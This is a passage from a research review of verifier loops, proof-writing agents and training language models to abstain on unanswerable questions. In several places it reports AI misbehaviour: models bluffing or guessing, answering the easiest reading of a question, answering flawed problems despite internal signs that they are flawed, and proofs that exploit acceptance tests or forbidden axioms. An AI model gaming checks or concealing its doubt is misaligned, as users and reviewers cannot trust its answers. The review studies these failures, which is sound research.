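*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) is the most direct test of new evidence. Its reasoner works through a question one fact at a time, and a separate verifier checks each step against the supplied passages before the next begins. If a step fails, the verifier explains the fault and how to correct it, and the reasoner may retry up to three times. The verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on valid and deliberately corrupted reasoning steps.

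In the main experiment, the reasoner had all the necessary passages from the start. Average accuracy over five models and three collections was 76.7% without verification, 75.2% when the reasoner checked its own steps, and 85.6% with the trained verifier. Repeated attempts can therefore help without new evidence if the verifier is good enough. The gains were smaller for two stronger models (3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.3 for GPT-5.4 mini) and, with only 300 questions each, may be due to chance. The verifier also had an advantage because it was trained on questions from the same three collections.

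Kwon and colleagues then removed one necessary passage from the passages supplied with each question and trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query. With the incomplete passages, three models answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. After one search with the verifier's query added three passages, they answered 85.8% correctly, nearly matching their average of about 86% in the main experiment, where nothing was missing.

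Out of 100 questions, such a search gives about 86 right answers and at most 14 wrong ones, while a verifier that detects the missing evidence and always abstains answers none. Not counting the extra calls, searching is better unless a wrong answer does about six times as much harm as a right one does good.

This comparison favours searching because the missing passage was always in the collection. Kwon and colleagues did not include questions where the search was bound to fail, and they did not score abstention. They also did not compare the search with another round of feedback on the incomplete passages, so part of the 41-point gain could in principle come from the second attempt. That part is probably small, since without the search the reasoner could get the missing fact only from memory or by guessing.

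### Refusals after several searches

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) is the only one of these studies to score refusals by a system that repeatedly searches for new evidence. It uses 200 questions that require an agent to discover a chain of linked articles in a closed copy of Wikipedia. One question asks for the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. The intended route goes from Cornes to his brother, then to the brother's stepmother, then to her husband. The designers hid each name in the chain until the agent opened the article before it.

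The study's own system, EvidenceLoop, runs three agents in parallel for up to three rounds and passes a summary of each round's findings to the next. It stores everything the agents read under reference numbers. To propose an answer, an agent must break it into separate claims and attach a stored source to each. A verifier then checks that the sources entail the claims, that the claims together support the answer, and that the answer addresses the question. If a proposal fails, the verifier reports what is wrong and the agent can continue searching.

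EvidenceLoop raised the share of questions DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly from 20.0% in a simple search loop to 25.0%. The difference is ten questions, a little over one standard error, though two other models also improved. The refusal score fell slightly from 18.8% to 18.0%. This F1 score combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of questions lacking evidence that the system refused. Both versions found the necessary evidence for 61.5% of the questions, so a system that refused every question would score about 56%. DeepSeek-R1's low scores therefore mean that it seldom refused when it should have, with or without claim-by-claim verification.

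In that ablation, removing the verifier had little effect on the reported measures. The score for using available evidence fell from 25.0% to 23.5%, and the search score fell by about three points. The ablation doesn't include refusals, so the verifier's effect on abstention is unknown. Every question also has an answer in the closed Wikipedia, and "lacking evidence" means only that the agent had neither found nor remembered the necessary facts. Such an agent should abstain or keep looking, but its situation differs from that of an agent asked a question the whole collection can't answer.

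### Whether another round is worth its cost

New evidence between rounds can make iteration worthwhile on answerable questions, especially when one fact is needed to find the next. The missing-passage experiment showed a far larger gain than most of the revision loops that had no new evidence. But that gain came from one search, and Dong and colleagues found almost no further gain from a sixth round after five. *Demystifying Deep Search* describes only one comparison of settings in detail, and it increased the number of parallel agents, not the number of rounds.

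Whether several rounds improve abstention is still untested. A fair experiment would mix questions whose missing evidence is in the collection with questions whose evidence is nowhere, and run the same system with one round and with several. It would also need a version that gets extra attempts but no new documents. None of these studies makes that comparison or reports abstention rates by round for both kinds of question. It is reasonable for a system that can recognise missing evidence to search once more before it abstains, but these studies do not show whether four or five further searches help when a question may have no answer.

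## Proof-writing agents that withhold an answer until it passes review

Multi-round loops between a reasoner and a verifier are already in regular use in research mathematics. A proof can run to dozens of pages, a single false step can invalidate it, and often only a few people can check it. Several systems therefore withhold a proof until a verifier accepts it, and some let the loop run for hours.

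### The author and the referee in Rethlas

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Rethlas, an open-source system with two agents, a generator and a verifier. The generator writes a proof as a series of lemmas (intermediate results), each with its own proof, and ends with the original statement word for word. The verifier examines the smallest steps of the argument, looks for missing hypotheses and checks the citations, then reports critical errors, gaps and hints for repair. The generator revises the proof and resubmits it. The verifier accepts a proof only if it finds no critical errors or gaps, so a correct proof that skips a step fails until the generator writes out that step.

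The generator keeps its working history from round to round, along with a searchable record of examples, failed approaches and verifier reports. The record is meant to stop it from returning to drafts that have already failed, as models often did in Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks. The generator may search the literature only in even-numbered rounds, so in odd-numbered rounds it can only think further about what it already has.

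Each submission goes to a new verifier, which receives the proof and its references but nothing about how the generator arrived at them. Liu's reason is that human authors and models both tend to accept their own proofs. A verifier that read the generator's reasoning might make the same mistake.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) built Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent for mathematics. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, they report that when they separated a model's finished answer from the reasoning behind it, the model recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its own conclusion.

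But a new context doesn't give a model new knowledge. Liu's sample instructions for Rethlas use the same model in both roles, and *Verification Mirage* found that models favour their own errors even in a new conversation.

### What it means when no proof passes

If no draft passes, Rethlas marks none as verified, but the user still has the last draft, the logs and the notes. In a version with a stricter verifier, the user sets the maximum number of rounds. Liu suggests 20 for a first attempt and notes that the user can resume the run later with more.

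Unlike the MM-AQA verifier, which could decide that a question had no answer, the Rethlas verifier judges only the draft it receives. A run that ends without a proof therefore shows only that Rethlas did not produce an acceptable one in the rounds it had.

Three Rethlas runs on a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, produced drafts, but none passed review. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had already proved the result in a paper he had not yet posted. Danus, a larger system that divides a problem among several generators and stores every lemma its verifier accepts, then found a proof in about five days. Because a proof existed, each Rethlas run was a false abstention when scored by the question. However, the logs show that the drafts mixed up closely related concepts, so withholding them was probably correct when scored by the draft.

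A run can also end without an answer because the statement it was asked to prove is false. Liu and a co-author asked Rethlas to prove or disprove that all the zeros of certain polynomials lie on the negative real axis, and it found a counterexample in just under five hours. If the prompt had asked only for a proof, the run could have ended with nothing, as the run on Cheng's true theorem did. Liu therefore advises users to write "prove or disprove" whenever a statement might be false. Even that prompt wouldn't settle the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

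### How often Aletheia answers, and how often it is right

Aletheia has three agents, a generator, a verifier and a reviser that repairs drafts. They work in a loop that stops when the verifier approves a solution or the loop reaches a preset limit on attempts. Aletheia can also return "No solution found". Feng, Trinh and colleagues tested it on three kinds of problem. The hardest were 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database still listed as open in December 2025.

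| Problems | Answers returned | Answers judged right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 at olympiad level | 29 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| 700 open Erdős problems | 212 (30%) | 6.5% |

The last figure covers the 200 Erdős answers that mathematicians could grade; the other 12 were too ambiguous. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that the model tends to answer the easiest reading of a question.

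The steep fall in precision need not mean that the verifier became much worse. Excluding the 63 technically correct answers and the 12 ambiguous ones leaves 625 problems. Aletheia returned a flawed proof for 137 of them (22%) and nothing for the other 488. If it had returned correct proofs for half of the 700 problems and flawed proofs for 22% of the rest, it would have answered 61% of the problems, and 82% of its answers would have been right. Those figures are close to the ones for the PhD-level exercises. The base models differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a verifier that approves flawed proofs at the same rate can leave mostly right answers on exercises and mostly wrong ones on open problems, where right proofs are rare.

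All these figures concern the answers that Aletheia returned. They don't show how many right proofs its verifier rejected along the way.

### Six answers to ten research problems

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (February 2026) published ten questions that had arisen in their own research. They had unpublished proofs for all ten and released them about a week later. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models. Both versions answered the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four. At least one version's answer won acceptance from all the experts consulted on five of the six questions, and from five of seven experts on the sixth, Problem 8.

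That result depends partly on human judgement, because the researchers used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem. Version A alone gave four right answers out of six, and version B gave five if Problem 8 counts. The organisers did not grade this first set, so the researchers also recruited the experts, some of whom had ties to Google. The organisers later ran a second set as a formal benchmark and graded four systems on it (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

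On First Proof, both versions of Aletheia had 60% coverage, and precision was 67% for A and 83% for B. The test is a much weaker measure of abstention. Every question had a known answer, so it can't show whether Aletheia declines unanswerable questions more readily than answerable ones. The four unanswered questions also include both cases where Aletheia declared that it had found no solution and cases where it ran out of time.

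Version B's blank for Problem 3 came from a check outside the loop. Its own verifier had evidently let an answer through. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Deep Think check all submissions in the role of a journal reviewer, and that check marked the answer wrong and removed it.

### Wrong proofs that passed

Version A's answer to Problem 7 got past the extra reviewer as well. The proof relied on a claim about when the Euler characteristic, a topological quantity, must be even. The rule used to justify that claim requires finiteness conditions, which the proof never established. The extra reviewer marked the proof as fixable and rewrote it, but the rewrite kept the fatal error, which human experts later found.

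Aletheia used about ten times more computation on Problem 7 than on any earlier problem, partly because it needed more exchanges to pass the verifier. The long review did not make the outcome reliable, since version A's answer was wrong even though version B's was right. The researchers first guessed that version B's proof was wrong too, and recognised that it was right only after a closer look.

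*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses version A's proof to test a proof-checking agent. The proof's real error is hard for GPT-5.4 to refute precisely because counterexamples are scarce, and an unguided checker is likely to attack an assumption that specialists in this setting take for granted. The researchers therefore stated that assumption in the text and removed the proof's second argument, so that the agent would have to look for the real error. A mistaken objection to a wrong proof still leads to the right verdict in a sequential pipeline, but in a loop it leads the generator to repair a sound step, and the next verifier may miss the unsound one.

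Human review also found a gap in the work of Iteris, a system for computational mathematics (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Iteris*, 2026). Iteris explores, plans and carries out tasks in a cycle, and one of its agents reviews proofs for gaps. It ran for more than a hundred rounds on each of two open problems. One asks how the costs of two methods for solving large systems of linear equations compare as the systems grow. In part of the analysis, Iteris derived a rate from a stronger assumption than it had justified. The researchers noticed this and repaired the argument in further work with the system.

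Some errors that pass review are small. Liu describes a question about algebraic groups on which GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To make citations checkable, Rethlas requires the full statement of every result it cites, so the generator cited a survey instead to avoid reproducing the book. The citation was wrong because the survey's version of the theorem lacked the part that the proof used.

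### Splitting the reviewer's job

A false approval does more damage in Danus because later lemmas can build on the wrongly approved one. Danus can revoke a lemma and everything that depends on it, but only after the error is found. Liu reports occasional false approvals and describes OSVerify, a stricter verifier that Liu helped develop.

OSVerify divides the review between two agents. The proposer breaks a proof into parts and lists possible errors, and the validator classifies each one as not real, minor or substantial. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b. The developers chose this weak model to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle.

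| Invalid proofs rejected | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The single judge's rates are zero because it could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. Since every method has the same limit, a higher rejection rate reflects better discrimination. If each method reached the 5% limit, d′ on the First Proof answers would be about 1.3 for the vote, 1.8 for OSVerify and 2.0 with the trained validator. Most of the stricter prompts and extra rounds in the earlier experiments did not produce gains that large.

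Even so, the best version accepted 38% of the invalid First Proof answers. In a long loop, a wrong proof would have many chances to pass such a verifier.

OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also found an error that stronger models missed. The error affected three places in an early draft of a number theory paper. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked the same draft in twelve independent rounds and found nothing wrong. This suggests that dividing the work differently can be more useful than repeating a check, but Liu co-wrote the paper and selected the example. The example also can't show how often OSVerify raises false objections to papers of this kind.

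### When a program checks the proof

Rethlas and Aletheia write proofs in ordinary language, so a language model has to judge every step. An agent can instead write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel can check each step mechanically.

Language models can do well on competition problems without formal checking. Feng, Trinh and colleagues cite a 2025 pipeline by Huang and Yang, in which separate solver and verifier roles brought GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But a user can't judge whether to trust a particular proof from a high score on problems with known solutions.

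*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of review in a workflow called HOA. For mathematics, a worker writes a Lean proof, and a program called Comparator checks that the theorem matches a trusted statement of the problem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts every step. The axiom check matters because a proof can compile even if it relies on a forbidden axiom.

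In HOA, a separate language-model reviewer checks whether the solution misreads the problem or exploits the acceptance test. The reviewer has no access to the worker's private reasoning and can't edit the proof. HOA accepts a solution only when every required check passes, and otherwise continues until it reaches its resource limit.

If the formal statement is correct, the kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so extra attempts can find correct proofs without letting more wrong ones through. On 100 research-level problems, GPT-5.6 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proved 34 in about 30 hours and then made no further progress. HOA with the same model proved 63 in 150 hours, so at least 29 of the problems Codex left unproved were provable.

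The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the original question. For the mathematics benchmarks, HOA starts from statements it treats as trusted. For physics problems, a model writes the Lean statement, and a reviewer compares it with the text and figures. The reviewer rejects a statement that omits a physical law or assumes the answer. A language model's judgment therefore determines which theorem the kernel checks. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully measure how often the reviewer accepts something it should reject.

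This weakness has already caused a dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. According to Liu, critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one. The same problem could arise with the 50 Erdős questions that Aletheia misread. Its answers were technically valid, so the kernel could have accepted the proofs if someone had formalised the misreadings.

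## Training the answering model to abstain without a verifier

A verifier adds at least one model call to every question. A reasoner trained to abstain can do so within the single call it already makes. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude from MM-AQA that such training is necessary for a better trade-off between accuracy and abstention, but they did not train a model. Other groups have trained models to abstain, and their results are the baseline that a verifier pipeline has to beat.

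### Why reasoners answer when they should not

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model by rewarding it when it solves a problem. Usually, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so the model learns to guess.

*AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 models and 20 datasets, measured how reasoning training affects abstention by comparing two ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. The reasoning versions abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where the fine-tuning had improved accuracy. Some of the questions in those subjects had been cut to their final sentence, and the models often invented the missing facts. The average comes from only two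 pairs of models, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Copies of Tülu 3 were released after each training stage, and comparing them shows where abstention can be lost. Imitating example answers and learning from human preferences both tended to raise abstention. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably right answers, lowered it. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

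Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but didn't restore its abstention on unanswerable questions, which stayed the same or fell. The reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning models may have become less willing to abstain without becoming worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Some evidence for this comes from the benchmark, where a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without significantly reducing the precision of their abstentions.

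### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that reasoning models notice a problem is flawed and answer anyway. They gave five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics problems altered to have no answer. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an undefined operation. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to such problems. In some failed runs, the model invented the missing information. In others, it repeated its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that the problem lacked information.

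When the researchers interrupted runs that were going in circles and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of them. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models could also often explain what was wrong with it. This is weaker evidence, because the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using a model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the classifiers were over 80% accurate; 80% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7 if both kinds of error are equally common. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of how the problems were altered, since the classifiers were trained on the same collection. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that their strong prompt raised correct abstention from 1% to 41% in one comparison. They offer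 a similar interpretation, that the models suppress signs of uncertainty rather than lack them.

Liu and colleagues then used the classifier as a monitor. When it indicates that a problem is probably unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction not to assume missing facts and lets the model stop early. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, correct abstentions rose from 21% to 74%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 67.3%. Stopping early without the instruction made invented answers more common. The study doesn't report false abstentions, but the small drop in accuracy shows that the system lost few right answers. The monitor does much of what a verifier does, but it uses the model's activations, which are unavailable to a verifier that reads only the answer.

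### Abstention in models of 2026

Newer models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong one. Both included the option "I abstain from answering".

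When the right answer was present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the two Gemini models about 6%, the three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and OpenAI's Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8), were the only statistically significant ones. Astra's two rates give a d′ of about 0.3.

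Astra may be able to recognise a flawed question despite this low figure. A model can notice that the right option is missing only if it knows the finding, and Astra had no access to the source paper. A model that doesn't know the finding has good reason to abstain on both versions of the question, but Wilcox and colleagues count one of those abstentions as false.

### Abstain-R1: rewarding the reason as well as the refusal

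In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and to explain what is missing. In one example, the model is asked for x² + y but given only a condition that determines x. The right reply is "I don't know", followed by an explanation that y is never defined.

The training began with about 4,600 worked examples for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, on a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable mathematics problems. Besides a point for correct formatting, replies earned these rewards:

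| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong or no explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference, but only during training. The finished model works alone.

When a question is answerable, the model loses a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. These rewards therefore train it to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to decline answerable ones that are too hard for it. If it would solve 60% of answerable questions and correctly explain 80% of its justified abstentions, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 65%. Without the penalty for false abstentions, the threshold would be 41%.

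The table gives results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from several fields. The d′ values are derived from the published rates.

| | Answerable accuracy | False abstentions | Correct abstentions | Correct abstention and explanation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen2.5 3B) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −0.43 |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% | 0.96 |
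| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% | 0.99 |
| Imitation only, with more examples | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% | 1.49 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 1.30 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for false abstentions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% | 1.28 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no special training | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 50.1% | 1.44 |

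Training raised correct abstentions from 9% to 68%, but putting five examples in the prompt raised them to 59% without training. Compared with that prompt, training produced more correct abstentions, fewer false ones and higher accuracy. It therefore improved discrimination, which most of the verifiers in the earlier experiments did not. Removing the penalty mostly moved the threshold, as expected from the calculation above. Both abstention rates rose by about 15 points, and d′ hardly changed.

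Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly, so learning to abstain seems to have lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Compared with that version, the model trained to abstain gave 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 answerable questions and 64 fewer answers per 100 unanswerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, training the model to abstain is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.14 times the credit for a right one. If one in ten is unanswerable, the penalty has to be more than about 0.6 times that credit.

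The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data, but training did not use Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set. On Abstain-QA, correct abstentions rose from 30% to 40% and false abstentions from 15% to 17%. This raised d′ from 0.50 to 0.71, still below DeepSeek-V3's 1.23. On a third set, SelfAware, correct abstentions rose from 82% to 91%, but Liang and colleagues give no false-abstention rate for it.

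Abstain-R1's explanations may be as valuable as its abstentions. A separate judge model accepted the explanations for about 81% of Abstain-R1's correct abstentions. A user who learns that y is undefined can define it, whereas the MM-AQA pipeline's "I don't know" doesn't explain what went wrong.

### Learning to abstain from success and failure

Abstain-R1 needs training questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outcome of each attempt. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Abstaining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of success is below c, so these rewards also teach a model to decline problems that are too hard for it.

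Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this scheme. Early in training, the model rarely succeeds, so abstaining earns more than trying. It soon abstains every time, and then it has no successes to learn from. In a maze task with an easily reached safe square, a reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square made the system always go there, and a reward of 0.1 made it almost never do so. Arora and colleagues prove that the learning signal shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes nearly certain, even if that outcome is not the best one. Their method, GracefulRL, therefore maximises a different quantity:

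(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

As the chance of success approaches zero, the first logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to solve the problem. Abstain-R1 has another protection against collapse into constant abstention, since a model that always abstained would lose a point on each answerable question, and these make up 70% of its training questions.

On AIME problems, a model trained with GracefulRL at c = 0.8 gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed. The GracefulRL model's success rate was just 3.1 points lower. If the success-only model never abstained, about 21% of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds of the GracefulRL model's. All AIME problems have answers, so the result concerns withholding wrong answers, not recognising unanswerable questions. A small model may also find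 it easier than usual to separate the problems it can solve from those it can't when most are far beyond it.

Arora and colleagues trained the language model on five values of c at once, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". An operator can therefore adjust the model's caution through the prompt, without retraining it or adding a verifier.

### Answering once directly and once in parts

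Some self-checks need no training. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model answer a question twice, once directly and once in parts. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the model is asked for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those. If the two final answers differ, the system abstains. The idea is that the answers should agree when the model has learned the relevant facts, and tend to vary when it is guessing.

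The researchers tested nine models on 1,433 questions that require several facts, giving the models no access to documents. They compared checking for disagreement with asking the model "Are you sure?" For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, checking for disagreement flagged 90% of the wrong answers, while asking flagged 37%. Based on the published scores, checking for disagreement also withheld about 8% of the right answers, compared with 11% for asking.

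But abstaining isn't always the best response to a disagreement. On the same questions, Llama was right 46% of the time when it answered directly and 72% when it answered in parts. Abstaining gave about 30 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than using the answers in parts, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times the credit for a right one.

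The strongest models gained little or no accuracy from answering in parts, so for them disagreement between answers is mainly useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. On HotpotQA, abstaining when GPT-5.1's answers disagreed caught roughly two-thirds of its wrong answers and withheld about 8% of its right ones. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 sometimes repeated the same wrong answer, and asking "Are you sure?" worked better. Abstaining when either check raised a doubt worked best.

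All these questions have answers, so they don't test whether the method can recognise unanswerable ones. The method also relies partly on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the parts and judged whether the two answers matched. Madhwal and colleagues checked the parts by hand, and they acknowledge that weaker models often can't divide a question reliably themselves.

### Abstaining to a coordinator

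In some systems, a coordinating model passes each request to a smaller specialist model trained for one kind of task. If the specialist abstains, the coordinator can ask the user for details or try another specialist. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two such specialists for an e-commerce assistant, one to select groups of customers and one to analyse sales.

A specialist can abstain for four reasons: the request is ambiguous, it lacks necessary information, it needs a function the specialist doesn't have, or it belongs with another specialist. For example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original specialist searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant reported that there were none. The retrained specialist replied that filters for gender and age were unavailable, and the coordinator told the merchant which filters existed.

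This system uses verifiers only to prepare the training data. People first labelled 1,202 requests, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for four judge models. The judges then labelled real requests, and the researchers kept an abstention label only if all four agreed on the reason. The final training set had about 13,900 examples, of which 1,086 were abstentions.

Training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9% on a test set of 4,000 requests. Listing the four reasons in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5%. All the improvement came from the customer-selection specialist, where about a quarter of requests called for abstention. The share hardly changed for sales analysis, where fewer than 2% of requests called for abstention.

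In a trial on 2,000 real requests, human experts judged 84% of the new system's responses successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. They also found that the specialists abstained on 70% of the requests that called for it, and that 93% of their abstentions were justified. Together with the reported accuracy of 93%, these figures imply a false-abstention rate of about 1% and a d′ of about 2.7. That d′ is far higher than any pipeline's on MM-AQA, but the task is narrower. A specialist with a fixed set of filters can learn which requests it can't handle, whereas MM-AQA's questions can be unanswerable in many unfamiliar ways.

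Xie and colleagues also estimate that, at 10 million requests a month, running one judge on every request instead would cost about $90,000 a month, and running all four would cost about $1.8 million. Labelling the data automatically and training the specialists cost $3,293 once, excluding human annotation. This comparison covers only cost. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on the 1,202 labelled requests and the specialists' on different ones, so a judge checking each answer might still catch requests the specialists miss.

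None of these studies tests a trained abstainer and a verifier pipeline on the same questions. Researchers could compare the two directly by training the reasoner from one of the MM-AQA pipelines to abstain, then testing it with and without its verifier on kinds of damage absent from its training.
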